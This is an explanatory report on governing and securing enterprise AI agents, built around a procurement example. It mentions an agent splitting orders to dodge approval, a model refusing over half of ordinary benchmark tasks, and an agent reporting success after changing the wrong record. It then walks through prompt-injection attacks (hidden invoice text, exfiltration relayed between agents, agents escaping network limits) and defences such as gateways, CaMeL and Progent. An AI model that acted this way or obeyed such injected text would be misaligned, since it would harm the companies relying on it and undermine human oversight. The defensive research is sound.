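The agent's access to data also needs limits. It needs the price lists of approved suppliers, but not the rest of their contracts or the personal files of employees. By default, MSD allows agents that come inside purchased software to work only within the vendor's own product. The vendor has tested its agent there, but perhaps nobody has tested it across several companies' systems.

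The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend granting temporary credentials for high-impact actions and checking authorisation again at each request. In their example of a failing procurement agent, the company had reviewed the agent's permissions only once, at the start. The agencies also advise that an agent should never be able to change its own privileges or decide when it needs human approval.

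### An inventory and a named owner

A company can apply its rules only to agents it knows about. IMDA calls the spread of agents without central management "agent sprawl", and recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. The procurement agent's entry in that system would list its purpose, vendor, model version, tools, data sources, spending limits and next review date.

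An inventory that depends on people registering their agents will miss the ones they forget or hide. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance addresses this by having systems refuse any agent that is not in the registry and having staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This works for agents that need the company's systems, but it will not catch an employee who pastes company data into an outside service.

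Each entry also needs an owner. In a case study from PwC Singapore, the "use case owner" of a report-writing system confirms that the system serves a real business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use. The manufacturer gives this role to its head of procurement, who understands what a bad order costs and has the authority to stop the agent. A software engineer might know more about how the agent works but would be poorly placed to decide how much purchasing risk the company should take.

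### Who does what

The owner cannot do everything. IMDA divides the work among four groups, and the manufacturer can assign them as follows.

| Group | Main duties | In the procurement example |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data and the route for escalating problems | The board allows agents to buy routine supplies but not to sign contracts |
| **Product team** | Builds or configures the agent, tests it, monitors it and teaches people to use it | The IT department connects the agent to the purchasing system and keeps its records current |
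| **Security team** | Sets minimum protections, studies likely attacks and tries to break the system | Security staff send the agent forged invoices |
| **Users** | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults | Buyers check orders and report odd choices of supplier |

PwC Singapore adds a separate technology risk team, which advises on access rights and regulatory requirements. Financial firms have long separated the people who assess a system from those who build it. The same precaution makes sense for agents, because a product team under pressure to launch has a reason to judge its own agent safe.

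Users have more responsibility than the table suggests, because they are often the only people who see a particular mistake. They can catch such mistakes only if they know what the agent is allowed to do. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives users of its recruiting agent a factsheet listing what the agent can do, such as summarising a candidate's profile, and what it cannot do, such as making a hiring decision.

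IMDA also warns that employees may lose skills when agents take over routine work. If the manufacturer's buyers have not placed an order themselves for a year, switching off the agent could stop purchasing, which would make managers reluctant to do it. The company can reduce this risk by having buyers handle some routine orders.

### Testing and phased release

Testing an agent means examining its steps as well as its final answer. IMDA recommends checking whether the agent completes the task, follows company policy, uses the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors. Testers should run each test several times.

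City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would give employees information they had no right to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested this with seven accounts and four subject areas. Testers logged in as a user with restricted access and led up to forbidden topics over several messages, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from a property account. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

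Logs of an agent's intermediate steps can help people detect a failure and work out its cause. Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details the application did not need. Its reasoning logs suggested that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew, two causes that reviewers could not have told apart from the final form alone.

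The manufacturer can test the agent by replaying old purchase requests in a copy of its purchasing system and adding traps, such as an invoice announcing new bank details. If the agent places no forbidden order in 300 varied tests, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of forbidden orders is below 1% for requests like those tested. At 480 small orders a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost five forbidden orders a month, so a clean test justifies only a limited release.

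Both the Singapore framework and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommend expanding an agent's use in stages. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two agents to use only on low-risk systems, and barred connections to MCP servers. During this first phase it built central logging and a procedure for approving MCP connections. It then began extending access to developers in other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

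The manufacturer's agent could spend its first month only proposing orders. In the second month it could place orders of up to $200, and later up to $1,000. The company should decide in advance what would justify each step, such as buyers correcting fewer than one proposal in 100. It should also be ready to go back a step if the agent fails, as the six agencies recommend.

### Change management

An agent and the conditions it works in can change after it passes its tests. The vendor may replace the model, a colleague may add a tool, or the company may start buying from another country. IMDA advises companies to define which events trigger a new review, including technical changes, changes in the business, a drop in performance and new regulation. A model update or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full review, while a small edit to a prompt may need only a light one.

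The lighter treatment of prompts is convenient but risky. IMDA itself warns that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system, and a single sentence added to a prompt can change how an agent handles every order. Rerunning the same tests after each edit would take the manufacturer little effort, because it already has the tests.

The company's own rules change as well. Microsoft expects new professionally built agents to meet its policies within 14 days of registration. In its experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance later, when Microsoft introduces a new policy, metric or deadline. A framework therefore needs a way to find and update agents that met the old rules but not the new ones.

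### Monitoring, incidents and retirement

Some problems will appear only once agents are in use. IMDA recommends that companies decide in advance which events trigger an alert and how to respond, from scheduling a review to stopping the agent immediately. Logs should be impossible to delete, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

The procurement agent normally places about 24 small orders a day, so ten in an hour would be unusual enough to alert a buyer. More serious signs should stop it automatically:

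- It tries to change its own permissions or reach suppliers' bank details.
- It submits a payment to an account that is not on file.
- It reaches a daily spending limit on two days in a row.
- Its logging fails, or nobody is available to approve an action that needs approval.

Any buyer can pause the agent, but only the head of procurement and the security team together can restart it. After a false alarm, the company has to order manually for a few hours.

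*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices covering incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include running drills, keeping evidence, notifying affected parties and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

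The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures without anyone having instructed it to. Actions caused by prompt injection do not count, because the attacker instructed them. If the procurement agent splits orders on its own initiative to avoid approval, that could be a control incident. If it pays a fraudster because of hidden text in an invoice, that is an ordinary cyber security incident. The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but the company should stop the agent in either case.

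Near-misses also deserve attention. If an agent tries to pay an unknown account and the payment system blocks the payment, the company loses no money, but the attempt shows that an earlier safeguard failed.

Retirement is the easiest stage to neglect because an unused agent causes no visible trouble. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and allows continued use of team agents only with confirmation that someone is still accountable for them. When the manufacturer retires its procurement agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials, pass open orders to a buyer and keep the logs. It should also find out which other systems rely on the agent's output, since other agents in the six agencies' scenario had come to trust the procurement agent without question.

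### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use with limits?

The frameworks differ on how much a company should let agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". IMDA has no such general restriction and instead asks companies to reduce the risk, assess what remains and decide whether they can accept it. Its case studies include two systems whose tasks would not ordinarily count as low-risk and non-sensitive. Terminal 3's payroll agent calculates and pays salaries, and an OCBC system drafts memos on where private banking clients' wealth came from. Both have strict safeguards: Terminal 3's agent never sees the salary figures or bank details, and staff at OCBC's private bank must approve the memos.

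The six agencies' headline advice is stricter than the rest of their guidance. They also recommend human approval, combined with agreement among several agents, for "high stakes actions", which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. Their conclusion advises companies to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and to expect unexpected behaviour until standards and evaluation methods mature. The restriction is therefore probably meant for present conditions and could loosen later.

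The disagreement is about whether a company can judge the remaining risk well enough to accept it. Tests give only a rough idea of how often an agent will fail, which supports the agencies' caution. But a company that can cap the loss does not always need to know how likely it is. The manufacturer can tolerate an agent that might waste $8,000 in a day, even without knowing the probability.

This reasoning does not extend to confidential data, because a spending limit does not cap the damage from a leak. Suppliers' negotiated prices are confidential, so on a strict reading of the six agencies' advice, the manufacturer should not let its agent see them. The manufacturer could restrict the agent to public catalogue prices and have a buyer apply the discounts. The agent would then save less work, and the manufacturer would have to decide whether it was still worth running.

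### What the law requires

No law requires a company to adopt the Singapore framework, the six agencies' guidance, NIST's practices or ISO/IEC 42001 simply because it uses agents. They can still affect a company's obligations indirectly. A customer may require an ISO certificate in a contract, and the law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might also consider what published guidance recommended.

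Ordinary law applies to what an agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered what a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother had died. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal did not accept this as a defence, because customers had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded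 the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The case has limited weight as a precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information rather than an agent that took actions. But its reasoning applies easily to agents. A company that lets an agent place orders in its name will struggle to persuade a supplier or a judge that the agent acted on its own behalf.

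The European Union has gone further and written duties for deployers into its AI Act. Most of them apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used for hiring, managing workers or assessing people's creditworthiness. A deployer of such a system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
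- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it presents a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. A company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

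These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Other laws, including data protection and employment law, continue to apply.

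The manufacturer's procurement agent would probably not count as high-risk, because buying gloves and spare parts is not among the listed uses. But if the manufacturer gave a general-purpose agent a new, high-risk job, such as ranking job applicants, and the vendor had not intended the product for any high-risk purpose, the manufacturer could become the system's "provider" under the Act. It would then take on the heavier duties of a company that puts a high-risk system on the market, including technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. An inventory that records each agent's approved purpose helps a company notice a change of purpose before it happens.

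### What a contract with a vendor can shift

A deployer can use its contract to pass some costs and tasks to the vendor. IMDA suggests provisions on security, performance and data protection, as well as disclosure of what the agent can do and how it handles data. The manufacturer should also ask for notice before the vendor changes the model, because otherwise the manufacturer's change reviews will start too late. It can also seek an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses.

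An indemnity moves money between the vendor and the deployer, but it does not remove the deployer's responsibility to anyone else. A passenger like Moffatt can still claim against the airline, regardless of its contract with the software supplier. A contract also cannot remove the deployer's duties to a regulator. For example, the deployer can pay a vendor to store the logs that the AI Act requires, but it still has to make sure that they exist.

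Limits on liability can make an indemnity worth much less than it seems. Suppose the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for its agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the agent leaks confidential supplier prices and the company loses $400,000, it can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor and must bear the other $340,000.

The product's technical features can therefore matter more than the indemnity. IMDA advises deployers to look for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool call. If a vendor cannot supply these, IMDA recommends considering another product, building one in-house or giving the agent a more limited task, such as one without access to sensitive data.

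## How do architectural controls limit what an agent can do?

Architectural controls act after an agent requests an action and before the system executes it. Some are simple, such as a gateway that checks each request against a list of rules. Others are more complex and track where every piece of data came from. The complex controls can stop attacks that the simple ones miss, but they take more engineering and block more legitimate work.

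### The tool gateway

In a company's software, the reference monitor usually takes the form of a tool gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe one that runs in a business platform for managing chains of stores. It makes six checks. Suppose the manufacturer's procurement agent asks such a gateway to pay a $640 invoice for gloves:

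1. **Format.** The gateway confirms that the request names an invoice and that the amount is a number.
2. **Permission.** It looks up whether the person the agent is working for may pay invoices.
3. **Scope.** It confirms that the invoice belongs to this company and this factory.
4. **Risk.** It applies the company's policy. The payment is under $1,000, the order and delivery records match, and the day's total is below the limit, so nobody needs to approve it. A larger payment would wait here for a finance officer.
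5. **Duplicates.** It checks that nobody has paid the invoice already, since an agent may repeat a request after a time-out.
6. **Execution and logging.** The payment system makes the payment, and the gateway records the request and the result.

Hidden text in the invoice might cause the model to request $6,400 instead. The gateway would still hold the payment because it compares numbers and records and doesn't process the hidden text. If the same rule were in a system prompt, it would be just one more piece of text influencing the model's output.

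*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defences against a language model that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from another model. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which screened the target model's answers before users saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the testers knew exactly which secrets to protect, and a company can rarely list everything it wants to keep private.

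A gateway also needs complete mediation, meaning there is no way around it. If the procurement agent can run commands on a server and find the payment system's password in a file, it can pay the invoice without going through the gateway.

Pan and Hou evaluated their system on 537 real tasks collected over four weeks. A single agent without controls completed 62.4% of them, and its rate of unreviewed high-risk operations was 12.8%. The full system completed 88.9%, with a rate of 0.5%. Besides the gateway, the full system also uses a second language model to review risky plans. With the gateway but without that reviewer, the rate was 6.3%, so the gateway does not explain all of the improvement. The test involved no attackers, so it does not show whether anyone could bypass the gateway.

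### Sandboxes and network limits

A gateway works best when an agent has a short list of tools. Coding agents and general-purpose assistants also write and run programs, and nobody can list in advance everything a program might do. Companies therefore run such agents in a sandbox, which limits what any program inside it can reach.

To sandbox a coding agent, a company might start a fresh container (an isolated environment on a shared computer), copy in only the files the task needs, and keep passwords and access keys outside. The container has no direct internet connection, so outgoing requests go to a proxy, a separate program that forwards requests to approved addresses and drops the rest. When the agent finishes, someone reviews the changed files and the company deletes the container.

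This limits the damage from a mistake or an attack even if nobody notices it. The main weakness is that an agent can still misuse the connections the company allows. In the cases described earlier, Claude Cowork uploaded files to an approved address, and OpenAI's agents got around their network limits through a shared package service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can likewise put sensitive data in a message that looks routine.

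Sandboxes and similar protections are also easy to set up badly. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can install new skills, and three similar open-source agents. One of the three, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, wraps an existing agent in a more secure environment. Several of the protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An operating system would separate them, so that an attacker who took over the text-processing code could not switch off the file access controls.

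Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques could fix many of these flaws. For now, running such an agent securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, so a company that keeps the default settings may have less protection than it thinks.

### Typed actions

Many business tasks do not require an agent to run programs. With typed actions, the model can only fill in a fixed form, and the company's existing software performs the action. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built such a system for an application that manages client records. Each action has a "contract" that lists its fields, who may use it and which function in the application carries it out.

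Suppose a user asks for a new client record for a company called Acme. The software works out which actions this user may take and shows the model only those. The model chooses "create client" and fills in the name. The software checks the form against the application's rules and reports that the email address and phone number are missing, so the model asks the user for them. The application then creates the record with the same code it runs when an employee fills in the form by hand, and its usual permission checks apply.

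Sohail and Haider tested the system on 25 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. With all controls on, it completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe actions. With permission filtering, form checks and confirmations switched off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong record. In one scenario, a user asked to update John's phone number when there were three clients called John. The system asked which one the user meant when all controls were on, but without those controls it picked one, entered the wrong data and reported success. The application's own permission checks could not catch this, because the user was allowed to edit all three records.

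The controls seem to have helped the model finish its work, partly because "email and phone are missing" is more useful feedback than "failed to create client". But the experiment was small, with one trial per scenario and no attackers. The way the researchers switched the controls off may also explain part of the gap. Without the confirmation step, the system sent the actions in multi-step tasks in rapid succession, and every such task failed.

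Typed actions suit routine work such as ordering supplies better than research or programming, where nobody can define every action in advance. They also take effort to maintain. In the test, a contract with missing default values caused five failures in a row before the developers corrected it.

### Permissions that change with the task

A fixed list of permissions doesn't suit an agent well, because the permissions it needs change with each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts an agent's permissions to each task.

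Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can restrict its inputs, for example by allowing messages to only one recipient. Rules that forbid take priority over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. It proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program called an SMT solver, which tests logical statements, then works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

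| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the rules | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **The user's request** | Allow a search for Alice's email and nothing else | These become the initial rules |
| **Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the messaging service Slack** | Also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Wider, so it needs approval |
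| **The user's Slack name** | Allow Slack posts only to that name | Narrower, so it takes effect automatically |
| **Recent emails, one with hidden text asking for the whole inbox** | Allow sending email, if the hidden text fools the model | Wider, so it needs approval |

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool outputs. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

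Those results come from a setting that approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When the rules stayed fixed after the first version, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. With human review, no attacks succeeded, although the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise a malicious address. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

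### Does Progent hold up in later tests?

A low attack success rate is weaker evidence that a defence works if the attacks existed before the defence did. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites twelve earlier defences, mostly filters and training methods, that had looked strong against fixed attacks. When other researchers tailored attacks to them, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

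Progent has done better so far. Shi and colleagues attacked its rule-writing model, for example with hidden instructions to allow every tool, but this raised the attack success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small-scale result because they used a single attack template on a weak model and did not try stronger automated attacks.

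Results are less favourable for coding agents. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and CaMeL, a system described below, to an agent that works by writing shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. Across five models, neither adaptation made a measurable difference to security, while a defence built into the model did. One likely reason is that a single shell command can combine several actions, which the software must separate before it can apply any rule. The result covers only these adaptations, but a company should not assume that a method tested on structured office tools will protect its programmers.

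### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Progent lets the model read untrusted text and then limits what it can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead sets the plan before any model reads untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a "privileged" model plans the work from the user's request, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, carries out the plan and checks each tool call against the company's policies.

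Suppose a buyer asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from the glove supplier:

1. The privileged model writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's bank account in the company's records, and pay.
2. The interpreter fetches the invoice and gives it to the quarantined model, which returns the amount.
3. The interpreter records that the amount came from the invoice and the account number from the company's records.
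4. It checks the payment against the company's policy and, if the policy allows it, calls the payment tool.

A hidden instruction in the invoice to send a copy of the company's price list has no effect, because the program has no step for sending one and the privileged model never reads the invoice. Narisetty and colleagues compare this to the defense against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers stopped it by setting the structure of each query before adding the user's text.

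The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount. The company needs a policy to catch that, such as a rule that the amount must match the order.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original tests, OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

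Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, retested CaMeL in October on newer models, with several agents working together, and found that it could fail when one agent gives work to another. In one test, they asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as data, but the coordinator then copied it into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent treated those instructions as a request from its own user and sent the email, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

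Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool. They compared the two versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks for each model:

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
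|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models. Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

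Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that opens an email and finds another task in it can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. Developers must also document exactly what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results.

CaMeL reduced task completion less for the strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those models also had less to gain from it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so adding it lowered the model's task completion rate by 13 percentage points with no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding much from the lack of successful attacks, because attackers who adapt have beaten every frontier model in larger tests.

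*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports this caution. On a selection of existing attack cases, a recent model resisted every attack without any defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model. With CaMeL, only 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed just 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that screens incoming text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. For an agent that can do little damage, the filter looks like the better choice.

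### Tracking where information goes

CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from, which is a form of information flow control. Ordinary access control determines only whether an agent may use something, while information flow control also governs what happens to the data afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. Access control must let the agent have the key, but information flow control can also ensure that the key is sent only to that server.

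Information-flow control attaches labels to data. One kind of label records how confidential the data is, and another records whether it comes from a trusted source. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If a procurement agent reads a confidential price list and an email from a stranger, anything it then writes is labeled both confidential and untrusted. The company's policy might prohibit confidential text from leaving the company and untrusted text from triggering a payment.

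Software cannot reliably determine which inputs shaped a language model's output, so the basic form of FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives the output the labels of everything the model has read. After the procurement agent has read one confidential price list, even an email to another supplier about a delivery date counts as confidential, and the policy blocks it. Researchers call this spread of restrictions label creep, and it may carry over to the agent's next task if the agent has a lasting memory.

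In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents, using more than 9,000 artificial tasks and no language model. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly than when they relayed messages through other agents, because an agent that passed on a message also picked up its label. In one set of tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending messages through a central agent added about five percentage points to the share of calls with a sensitive label. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread.

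Adding agents also helped, but in the best-connected groups the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label.

Labels can also lead to both false alarms and missed cases. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 cases in which the labelled data had no effect on the agent's later action, and FIDES flagged 94 of them. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data affected the action indirectly, by influencing a decision.

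A newer method estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the other labels. In *Sightline* (2026), this removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent running Qwen3-8B, but it missed a real flow of information in 3.9% of episodes. That error rate might be acceptable for glove prices but not for medical records. The method also gives up some of the certainty that made information flow control attractive. Another option, mentioned in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, is to have a person approve particular releases of information.

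### Turning a company's rules into policy

All these controls depend on someone turning ordinary instructions into exact rules, which is as hard for payments as for the sensitive data discussed earlier. To enforce "don't pay for goods we haven't received" in software, someone has to decide which database entry proves that goods have arrived, how to treat a partial delivery, and whether the rule covers deposits and software licences. If the system refuses anything the rules don't mention, a forgotten case leads to a blocked payment, which annoys people but gets noticed. If it allows such cases, the gap may stay hidden until someone exploits it. The company can find some forgotten cases by running last year's payments through the rules before enforcing them.

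Progent's solver can prove that one set of rules is narrower than another, but not that either set matches what the user wanted. Most attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and the rule-writing model allowed those tools. Shi and colleagues could stop all of these attacks with rules written by people who knew which tools to trust. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people also make mistakes writing such rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent's update process to loosen its restrictions.

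Information flow control also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally treat whatever the user types as trusted. If an employee pastes in text from a website, that text is mislabeled as trusted. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

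### Permitted steps and unguarded routes

A policy that judges each call separately can miss a harmful combination. The procurement agent may need to read one supplier's price list and email another supplier about an order. Both calls are legitimate, but together they can leak the first supplier's prices to the second. Information flow control can catch this, but it causes the label creep described above. Other systems restrict the order of steps. Sohail and Haider describe one called Agent-C, which can require an agent to verify someone's identity before it opens their data. But someone has to anticipate each dangerous sequence.

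Fixing the plan also leaves some room for manipulation. A CaMeL program might pay an invoice today if it is overdue and wait otherwise, so a supplier can control when it pays by lying about the due date. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a breach of the plan. Shi and colleagues similarly exclude attacks that persuade a travel agent to book one genuine hotel instead of another, because the permissions the task requires allow that booking.

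The rules may not cover every tool an agent can use. A company can place Progent in front of a finished product without changing the product's code, but Progent then covers only the tools the product reaches through MCP. To cover built-in tools too, developers have to add Progent to the agent itself. A company that buys its agent usually cannot do that, so it should ask the vendor which tools are built in.

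### What the controls cost, and which ones have been tested

Sorting tasks by risk before choosing controls can work better than applying every check to every task. When Pan and Hou matched the checks to the risk, the average task took 22.4 seconds and cost $0.041, compared with 42.1 seconds and $0.098 when they applied every check. The lighter system also completed slightly more tasks, 88.9% against 85.2%, because the full set of checks caused time-outs and unnecessary interruptions on simple tasks.

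The systems differ in how much testing stands behind them:

| System | Where researchers tested it | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool gateway (Pan and Hou)** | 537 tasks from a live business platform | None |
| **Typed actions (Sohail and Haider)** | 25 scenarios in a business application | None |
| **Progent** | AgentDojo, ASB and an independent retest | Fixed attacks and a few that adapt |
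| **CaMeL and multi-CaMeL** | AgentDojo and related benchmarks | Mainly fixed attacks |
| **FIDES** | Benchmarks, including one on the accuracy of its labels | Fixed attacks |

Several other proposals are only designs. The programmer Simon Willison suggested the split between two models in 2023 without testing it, and CaMeL later put the idea into practice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes writing CaMeL's plans in a stricter language than Python, which would make it easier to prove where information can go. The five principles in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* are also untested as a complete system.

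These controls were tested against attackers only on benchmarks, and the two systems tested in business software faced no attacker. A company that adopts any of these controls will therefore have to attack its own installation to find out how well the control works.

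## How are an agent's identity, connections and third-party tools controlled?

To approve or reject an invoice payment, a tool gateway needs to identify which agent is making the request and on whose behalf. Integration controls provide that information. Most of them come from identity and access management, the standard practice of giving each employee an account, checking who is logging in and limiting what each account can do.

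### Why an agent needs its own identity

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on industry comments, describes lending an agent a person's password to give it access as a common but bad practice. If a buyer and an agent share a password, the purchasing system cannot tell them apart, and the buyer can plausibly blame the agent for any order that goes wrong. This is a particular problem for financial transactions and health records, which often require non-repudiation, meaning that a person who authorised something cannot credibly deny it later.

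A separate identity also makes an agent easier to stop. The manufacturer in the earlier example can cancel its procurement agent's credentials without locking a buyer out of email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. IMDA recommends tying each identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent so the company can establish who is accountable. It also recommends recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person.

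### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose the manufacturer runs a second agent, which records deliveries after warehouse staff confirm them. The company could have both agents share one service account, let each act with its user's rights, or give each its own identity and delegate limited rights to it.

| Arrangement | What an attacker who hijacks the procurement agent can reach | What the log shows afterwards |
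|---|---|---|
| **Shared service account** | Everything that either agent can reach | The name of the account, but not which agent used it or for whom |
| **The user's own rights** | Everything that the buyer can reach, including email and contracts | The buyer, as if no agent had been involved |
| **Separate identity with delegated rights** | Only what the agent, the buyer and the current task all permit | The agent, and the buyer it was acting for |

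The shared account is dangerous because it combines rights that the company meant to keep apart. The manufacturer pays small invoices automatically when the order, the delivery record and the invoice match. A hijacked agent that can write all the company's own records can make them match, so the check no longer protects against it. If the account's password leaks, the company also has to replace it for both agents at once.

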